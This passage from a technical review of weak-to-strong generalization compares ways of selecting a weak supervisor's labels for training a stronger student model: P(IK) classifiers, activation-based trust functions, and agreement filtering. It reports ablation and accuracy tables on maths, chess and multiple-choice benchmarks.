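The selective method came out ahead in all six comparisons, but it had an advantage the others lacked, because its student also trained on true labels from ARC. The researchers separated the parts of the method with the Qwen supervisor:

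| Version | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Smoothed labels only | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| P(IK) training on ARC, without selecting labels | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| P(IK) training and selection, without smoothing | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Full method | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Learning to predict P(IK) on ARC raised PGR by between 0.08 and 0.20 even when the researchers didn't use the scores. Adding selection between the two models' answers gained only another 0.03 to 0.08, so most of the improvement over plain fine-tuning on SciQ and BoolQ didn't require it. Smoothing alone helped on the same two datasets, which fits the neighbour view, but it is hard to say why it helped so much, given how little it could change a confident label.

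The method also depends on the classifier identifying which questions the student gets right on unfamiliar tasks. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random question the student gets right above a random one it gets wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. After training on ARC, the classifier scored 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but only 0.64 on the commonsense dataset Winogrande and 0.48 on the maths problems of GSM8K, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers consider this decent generalization, but the classifier failed on maths, one of the two hardest tasks for this student, so it gives no good basis there for replacing the supervisor's labels.

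### Judging labels from the supervisor's activations

Trust functions are instead meant to remove wrong labels before the student sees them. They are the small networks mentioned earlier, which Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained on labelled questions to estimate how likely the supervisor's answer is to be right. The input is the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final token of its answer. The student then trains on the labels with the highest trust scores.

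The aim is to catch errors that have high output confidence. In one test, a Gemma 3 model of 1 billion parameters supervised a Llama 3.1 model of 8 billion on maths problems. The network learned from GSM8K and then chose 500 labels from MATH, a harder set of problems. The student's accuracy on 500 test problems was:

| Training labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% |
| Random weak labels | 43.0% |
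| Labels with the highest output confidence | 41.3% |
| Labels with the highest stated confidence | 44.2% |
| Labels with the highest trust scores | 51.1% |
| True labels | 51.7% |

The student did worse after training on the supervisor's most confident labels than it had before training. The difference from random labels is small for 500 problems, but there is no sign that output confidence helped. The supervisor's activations did contain useful information, since 95% of the labels with the highest trust scores were right.

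Output confidence was more useful on chess. Here the supervisor was a Qwen model of 0.6 billion parameters that solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles:

| Training labels | 1.7B student | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weak labels | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Random weak labels, matched for difficulty | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| Highest output confidence | 23.0% | 36.9% | 36.3% | 37.5% |
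| Highest trust scores | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| True labels | 23.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |

The 4-billion-parameter student did best with labels chosen by output confidence. For the largest student, those labels were no better than randomly chosen ones, while choosing labels by trust score gained six points. How well output confidence works therefore depends on the task and the student. Asking the supervisor to state its confidence worked worse, and beat random selection only for the 4-billion-parameter student.

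High trust scores favour easier puzzles, which could explain the students' gains. To test this, Uzunoğlu and colleagues drew random labels with the same mix of difficulty (second row of the table). The easier mix accounted for most of the smallest student's gain and about a third of the next smallest's, but none of the gain for the two largest. Those two must have benefited from something else, most obviously more accurate labels.

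Some of the remaining errors may have been good moves. About 5% of the chosen moves differed from the dataset's answer, but a chess engine rated many of them as good alternatives. Replacing them with the dataset's moves made all four students slightly worse.

The multiple-choice results need more caution. After training on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the network distinguished right labels from wrong ones almost perfectly on ARC and OpenBookQA, with an AUROC of at least 0.996, even though the supervisors' average accuracy across the benchmarks was only 43% and 53%. On SciQ and SocialIQA, its AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.85. Uzunoğlu and colleagues credit the size of the MMLU training set, about 100,000 questions. But that set draws on older benchmarks, apparently including ARC and OpenBookQA, so the network may have learned the true answers to some of the questions it later judged.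 The chess and maths experiments don't seem to have this problem.

A trust function also needs labelled examples from a similar task. On chess, 1,000 examples gave an AUROC of 0.84 and 50,000 gave 0.96. A network trained on chess scored only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, barely better than guessing. The need for labels is a serious limitation if nobody can check any answers on the target task.

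We learn more from these experiments about finding errors than about why students copy them, because the student never trains on the labels that the trust function rejects. The results support choosing which labels to train on by how likely each one is to be right. The supervisor's output confidence is one way to estimate that likelihood, but it is sometimes inaccurate.

### What discarding unsure labels costs

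Even a good estimate can lead to bad choices about what to discard. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, measured a supervisor's confidence by having it answer each maths problem ten times and counting how often it gave its most common answer. They kept only the problems above a chosen level of agreement and trained the student on those. The supervisors were Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, and the students were the 70-billion and 67-billion-parameter models from the same families. On MATH, the students' accuracy was:

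| Minimum agreement | Llama 3 student | DeepSeek student |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 27.2% | 16.8% |
| 30% | 27.2% | 21.2% |
| 50% | 30.0% | 17.6% |
| 70% | 34.4% | 16.4% |
| 90% | 32.6% | 12.0% |

The labels became more accurate as the threshold rose, but past a certain point the students got worse. When Shi and colleagues kept only the problems on which all ten answers agreed, the Llama student fell to 22.6%, below its supervisor's 23.8%. The best threshold was 70% for one student and 30% for the other, and finding these thresholds required knowing the correct answers.

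Filtering removed much of the hard material. Between the loosest and strictest filters for the Llama models, average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of problems on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Stricter filters also leave fewer problems, so some of the decline may come from having less data.

The problems the supervisor is unsure about are the ones it has most likely labeled wrong, but also the ones a stronger student could learn most from. Dropping them removes the supervisor's unsure errors, which are probably the easiest to override anyway, according to the margin view. The confident errors remain and make up a larger share of the mistakes in the training data.
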